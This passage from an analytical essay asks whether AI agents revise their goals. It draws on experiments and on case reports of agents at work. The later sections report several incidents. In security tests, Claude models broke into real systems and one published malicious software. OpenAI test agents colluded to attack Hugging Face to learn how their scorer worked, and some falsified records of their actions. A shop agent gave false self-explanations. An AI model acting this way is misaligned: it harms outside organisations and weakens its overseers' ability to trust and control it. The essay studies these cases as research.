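They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts at each item. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Since harder questions also prompt longer reasoning, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts varied more but were about as accurate.

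On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose as models grew, though the trend was noisy. The researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

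The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model that almost never errs could score near 1 if its few errors varied, and it could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. RobertM adds that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' errors. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Another defended the finding about length as extremely robust, and pointed out that a model with a hidden goal would make consistent errors, which would count as bias under the measure.

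*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions even the interpretation of the result about length. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one. The extra variation might then come from the questions and not from any property of the models.

The main difficulty in using this measure to tell fixed ends from revisable ones is that it compares separate runs, while an agent changes its ends within a run. Agent B might have a fixed end but poor control over its actions, or it might settle on a definite end in each run, but not always the same one. An agent that revised its ends sensibly could also finish in different places after meeting different obstacles. To separate these cases, researchers would have to check whether the errors within a single run point the same way, which Hägele and colleagues say they did not study.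 Their results do count against the idea that these models pursued the same wrong goal on every attempt at the long tasks, but most of the tasks had a correct answer and offered little else to pursue.

### Agents told to do what they want

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) avoided the influence of an assigned goal by giving agents no task. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agents could store notes and message an operator, who replied briefly. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note that it would read at the start of the next.

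In seven of the 18 runs, the agents gave themselves projects. In four, they ran experiments on their own behaviour, such as predicting what they would do first in the next cycle. In the other seven, they wrote philosophy, mainly about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider ran the models with little or no randomness in their outputs, which may have made the repeated runs more alike.

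One o3 agent set out to build a store of knowledge and began reading about ant colonies. While studying how ant-inspired routing programs fail, it thought of adding a "negative pheromone", a signal that repels. It spent the remaining cycles turning this idea into an algorithm, analysing it mathematically, and writing and checking a program it had no means of running. Like Dewey's archers, it found its target through an activity it was already engaged in. The new end also served the original one, so this is a good example of an end-in-view taking shape, but not of one being revised.

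A Claude Opus 4.1 agent came closer to revision. It had connected its own situation with Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems, and the operator challenged the connection. The agent wrote that it tended to prefer "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections", and turned to scientific theories instead. It changed direction because of a criticism and could say why, but it may only have been deferring to the operator. No copy of the agent was run without the criticism for comparison.

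The prompt was less neutral than it sounds. It included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want", but it also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration, told it that it must choose what to explore, and explained its cycles and its memory. This description of the agent's unusual existence gave it an obvious subject to write about. The prompt can't explain the differences between models, though, because they all received the same one. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues that an agent's self-chosen goals always stay within the limits of its prompt and design, even if the prompt only asks for creative impact. *OpenLife* (2026) likewise describes agents with no fixed objective and looks for persistence and shifts of strategy, but an agent can shift its strategy many times without changing its end.

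In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave models a narrower choice. In each of 144 rounds, a player picked one of six potions and tried to brew it by guessing the ingredients in the right order. After the rounds, players took a surprise test on all the potions. The 175 human players tended to learn a recipe, move on, and later practise the recipes in turn. They chose the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time.

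Most of the models were much more repetitive. In a version with acrobatic moves instead of potions, GPT-5 repeated its previous goal 99% of the time. It succeeded in 95% of rounds but got only 25% right in the final test. A fixed preference for immediate success would explain this, but it would not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, with random sampling turned off, settled on the first potion in the list and repeated its choice 97% of the time while succeeding in only 6% of rounds. That looks like a habit that failure did not interrupt. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the human players. It moved between potions and learned nearly all the recipes, as an agent with a lasting aim of mastering the game would.

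Molinaro and colleagues also adapted a game in which players fill nets with one kind of sea animal while the number available of each kind keeps changing. Players who switch to another animal lose their progress on the current net. People often persist too long, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar bias, but most of the other models differed from people. Every full net earns one point regardless of the animal, so the animals are only a means to earning points. The game can therefore show whether a player is slow to give up a subgoal, but not whether the player has revised an end.

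### Is there one agent to have the end?

All of this assumes that the agent that finishes a task is the one that started it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that language-model agents reliably meet this condition. They argue that an ordinary agent has to be distinguishable from its surroundings, continue through a session, persist from one session to another, and act consistently. A language model stores nothing between calls, gives different answers to the same prompt, reacts strongly to small changes of wording, and interacts with the world only through text. In their view, adding a memory does not solve the problem, because the memory is only more text in the prompt, which someone can cut, reorder or give to another model.

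Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies change too. They reply that a person persists however anyone describes them, and that stable legal practices hold a company together. But the company example also counts against their argument, because a harness that reliably saves and reloads an agent's records could do for the agent what the law does for a company. They accept that how much the instability matters is largely an empirical question, and in *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) they propose ways to measure it.

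In Menon and colleagues' handovers, where a new model inherited GPT-4o mini's record, Qwen3-235B continued the drift and GPT-5.1 corrected it, so what the agent pursued depended on both the weights and the record. The models that kept seeking profit after their instructions had changed are counterexamples to the claim in *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) that language models take their objectives afresh from the latest prompt. It makes more sense to treat the model, the harness and the record together as the agent. That agent lasts at least as long as a task, which is long enough to learn something and revise an end.

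Persistence across tasks is harder to establish. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a deployed agent keeps an explicit identity, installed by its operators, through ordinary use and authorised changes. An end that the agent had revised for itself would not be part of that identity, so the benchmark might count a sensible revision as a failure.

### An experiment that could detect revision

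*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no agreed criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from goal drift. The following experiment, which nobody appears to have run, would supply one for a simple case.

An agent with no assigned task chooses between transcribing an archive of old letters and indexing it by subject. Indexing takes 10 working steps. Researchers vary the number of steps transcription takes and find that the agent prefers to transcribe as long as this takes no more than 30 steps. They save the context at this point and make three groups of copies.

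The first group starts transcribing and finds the scans so poor that the job will take 60 steps. These copies should give up and make the index, whether or not their ends are fixed. The second group gets clean scans and transcribes for the same number of steps. The third also gets clean scans but is assigned the index. Every copy then receives a new archive and a program that reads poor scans in few steps, and tries the program on a few pages to see how well it works. The researchers again measure the most steps each copy will spend on transcribing. The figures below illustrate what each explanation predicts.

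| Explanation | Met poor scans | Transcribed clean scans | Assigned the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Revision after meeting the obstacle | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Drift over time | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Habit of doing the most recent job | 15 | 30 or more | 15 |

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that an agent does better to repair a damaged plan up to a single threshold of damage and to abandon it beyond that. An agent with a fixed end should therefore give up when the cost rises past some level and come back when it falls below the same level, apart from any difference due to the cost of switching.

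A lower figure in the first group alone would be evidence of revision, but the researchers would need to rule out lingering distrust of the scans. Before each copy chooses, they could ask it how many steps it expects the new job to take. A lower figure in the third group could reflect habit, or the agent may have learned what an index is good for by making one. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could tell the agent that nobody will use the index and see whether it reconsiders. Each group would need dozens of copies because answers vary so much between runs.

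The researchers could also clear the context before the second archive arrives, leaving only the agent's own notes. A revised end that survived this could last beyond a single task. The researchers would have to check the notes, since *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that compressing an agent's context can silently remove what was guiding it.

If all three groups still spent up to 30 steps, that would not show that the agent's ends can never change. Dewey's walker may well want to go to the lake again once there is a bridge, and an agent might revise its ends only after a more serious difficulty than bad scans. The trading experiments suggest that older models would produce the pattern for habit, but they are much weaker evidence about models that reason before acting.

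## Case reports of agents at work

Developers and outside investigators have published detailed accounts of several cases in which agents at work ran into persuasive customers, impossible tasks or faulty equipment. These accounts are weaker evidence about causes than experiments, in which researchers can choose the obstacle and compare the agent with a copy that never meets it. They usually lack such a comparison, but they describe pressures that researchers might not have thought to test.

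### A shop that kept giving discounts

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

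The customers, mostly Anthropic staff, soon talked Claudius into handing out discount codes. It also gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. The cubes had started as one employee's joke, but Claudius began selling "specialty metal items", quoted prices without checking costs, and sold at a loss. One employee asked why it gave staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

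Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. An expected-utility account could explain the discounts by assuming that Claudius valued both profit and pleasing customers. But that would not explain its response to a customer who offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, although a sale would have earned about $85 and pleased the customer. It may have suspected a joke, since staff often tried to trick it. If it did not, a habit of giving agreeable replies explains both cases better, because granting a discount and promising to keep a request in mind are both agreeable replies.

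The plan to end discounts is the closest the trial came to a revision. Claudius had learned something about the consequences of its policy and announced a different one. Anthropic describes memory as a substantial problem in this phase, so Claudius may then have forgotten the plan, which would be drift. Or it may have remembered the plan but failed to apply it when the next customer politely asked for a discount, which would be a habit overriding a decision.

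Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had access to the purchase price of each item and better tools for research and for keeping track of customers. It also had a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on financial requests. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Such increases could cost more than the cut in discounts saved. For example, if a discount costs $1 and a refund $5, cutting discounts from 100 to 20 saves $80, while raising refunds from 10 to 30 costs $100.

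This pattern is some evidence that the agents had a lasting end, which was to please customers. If they had only a habit of issuing discount codes, customers should have received less once the codes became rare. Instead, the agents were generous in other ways, as they would be if they pursued that end by whatever means were left. The evidence is weakened by the fact that Cash granted the refunds while Claudius had granted most of the discounts, although both ran on the same underlying model.

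Forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, it now had to research the price and delivery time. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. This did not require changing Claudius's goals. The routine made it consider the consequences of a promise before making one, which is what Dewey thought deliberation should do. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end of the phase. But the models, tools and prompts had all changed, and the customers had grown tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

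The agents did drop one plan for good. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled it. Either account can explain this, since the agents had learned that a means was illegal. Cancelling a contract also takes only one decision, whereas the agents have to apply a policy against discounts again with every later customer.

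### Two research projects

A shop has an obvious measure of success, but a researcher often has to decide what would count as an answer. Dewey saw defining the problem as part of solving it, so his account should fit open-ended research better than most tasks people give to agents.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and a further budget for experiments.

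The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Engineering did not cause the low scores, since the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

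In the detector project, the agent changed its aim. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small experiments, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called the inference from a few failed attempts "a huge leap".

This looks like a revision of ends, because the agent adopted a different end after learning that its means had failed. Someone who thinks ends are fixed can reply that the agent's end was always to produce an acceptable paper, as instructed, and that the detector was only a means. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agents had to submit something, which may have encouraged the negative result.

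But the agent did not behave much like one maximising its chance of acceptance. It left 59% of its model budget, about $1,770, unspent, although its own reviewer still rated the paper a "Weak Reject" and the money had no other use. Both agents also gave up their more marketable claims when experiments went against them. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented data to support a more attractive conclusion, though an agent that cared only about acceptance would have had a reason to.

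The personality project went wrong in a similar way. The agent planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours because it gave some basic positive results. When an early test of its main claim failed, it switched to a weaker claim. David Africa, one of the original authors, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each ...".

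In their reviews, other AI systems raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have given a fresh copy of themselves the original question without the history of failed attempts, but they rarely used copies to start again. Their aims were therefore quite easy to change, but they changed them only to attempt less.

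Some of the failures involved drift from the instructions. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to information lost when the system compressed the agents' context. A software fault also reset the agent's session 14 times in the detector project and five times in the other project. The researchers doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two papers failed in the same ways.

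They repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found better data than the first agent did, but it also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and reported a negative finding. The similar outcome makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to one model or harness.

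Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The study's coauthors disagree about the diagnosis, with some blaming a lack of creativity and others faulty reasoning or a premature commitment to one idea. Premature commitment is the most relevant possibility here, because an agent that commits too early has less chance to learn what its end involves.

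### Security tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model was told to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. None of the instructions listed the systems included in the exercise.

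In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps.

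Mythos 5 seems to have interpreted the facts in whatever way allowed it to continue. Even if the agent's end never changed, this fits poorly with the expected-utility model, which keeps beliefs separate from wishes.

Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the record and altered what it saw. When the model was shown stronger evidence that the target was real, just before it committed to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real more often (88% of the time, up from about 11%), but it went ahead about as often as before. When a message stated outright that the system was real, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

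A fixed utility function can accommodate this. If success adds 10 to the agent's utility and harming a real organisation subtracts 12, the agent should continue until the probability of harm exceeds 10/12, about 0.83. Those utilities would be very reckless, and recklessness is one of the two faults Anthropic identified, along with biased reasoning.

Another result fits a fixed utility function less well. Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. This fell to 55% when the model had taken one step since the reminder, 45% after two steps and 40% after three. If the model had a fixed utility function, the effect should not have faded so quickly, because the reminder was still in the context and just as true. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the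 same pattern in two other incidents. It looks like a habit that the agent formed during the task, as when GPT-4o mini kept buying the wrong stocks.

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that it had found a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Changes to the record had these effects on how often it engaged with the company's system:

| Change to what the model saw | Reruns in which it engaged |
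|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| More evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Here a belief about permission guided the action, much as the expected-utility model would predict for an agent that wanted to complete its task within the rules. But the agent rarely examined that belief. It raised the question of authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, though it always conceded the point when asked who had given permission.

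Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, so the break-ins are best described as ordinary subgoals. The models were also not determined to finish no matter what. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so did not work. An internal research model carried on after its target went offline, but when Anthropic reran it from that point with an added instruction allowing it to end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four steps every time.

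Dewey's account describes these agents rather badly. He expected people to reconsider what they are doing when they are blocked, whereas these agents mostly looked for another way to do it. But his criticism that pursuing an end in isolation lets people overlook side effects fits them well. After it reached the internet, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, although its plan depended on the answer.

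Anthropic's proposed remedy, which also partly resembles Dewey's, is to train models on tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and reward them only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this and similar training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The training may teach a model to consider whether an end is worth the means it requires, or it may only teach a habit of stopping.

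### Agents that studied their scorer

A much larger incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents on tasks that required them to exploit specified software weaknesses. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

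Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed, as was the case for an estimated 30–40% of the tasks in this test. They had found a way to work out the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding clues. METR understands that OpenAI was not running that check, so the answers the agents already had could have passed.

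The agents' goal was a passing score. To get it they needed to fool the scorer, to fool the scorer they needed to understand it, and to understand it they sought access to Hugging Face. On this reading, the attack was a subgoal, and their final goal stayed the same. Turner tests whether an agent's final goal is reward itself by asking whether it would give up a finished task for reward. Agents with impossible tasks never had that choice, so the test can't show that reward was their goal.

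Some of the agents' conduct is harder to explain by a fixed wish to pass. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but would give the others useful information. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to join an experiment that would reduce its chance of passing from 0.05 to zero. An agent that is certain to fail loses nothing by helping, and recruiters did look for agents with little budget left or with records that they thought had already disqualified them. That explains some of the volunteers, and for the rest METR mentions a general inclination to help "peers".

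A pragmatist could say that helping the group became an end for the agents once they had begun to work together. But OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Either would mean that they were already disposed to help before they began working together. Comparing agents could also show whether they volunteered out of concern for their own scores. If those likely to pass volunteered as readily as those unlikely to pass, that concern did not guide them.

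METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours quickly joined in anyway. As with Mythos 5, knowing about a consequence was not enough to change what the agents did.

### Selection and self-explanation

People write case reports about events that stand out. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The incidents occurred in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. In simulations designed to recreate the conditions, with an automated tester trying to provoke severely harmful actions, Mythos 5 took one in 82% of runs. Neither figure measures how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary work.

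The cases also differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. Anthropic warned in its original report, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, that the incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". One model may have stopped where another carried on because of different instructions, a different target or chance. In the original run, the internal research model eventually recognised a real company and left it alone, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. A report based on the original run alone would have made the model look much more cautious than it was.

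Agents' explanations of their own behavior need particular care. During the shop trial, Claudius spent part of two days claiming to be a human who could deliver goods in a blazer and tie. It recovered after writing in its notes that Anthropic's security staff had told it the episode was an April Fool's joke. No such meeting had taken place, but the false explanation apparently helped to change what the agent did next. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they would stay private, and in 13% otherwise.

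The records in the Hugging Face case are imperfect. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained small tests in which agents had falsified the record of their actions. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

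Reruns like Anthropic's can turn part of a case into an experiment, although an agent restarted in the middle of misbehaviour may continue partly because of what is already in its context. Anthropic could use the same method for the shop by restarting copies of Claudius from the day it announced the end of discounts, keeping the plan in context for some and removing it for others, and sending each the same persuasive customer. If the copies with the plan gave discounts as often as those without it, forgetting would not explain the discounts.
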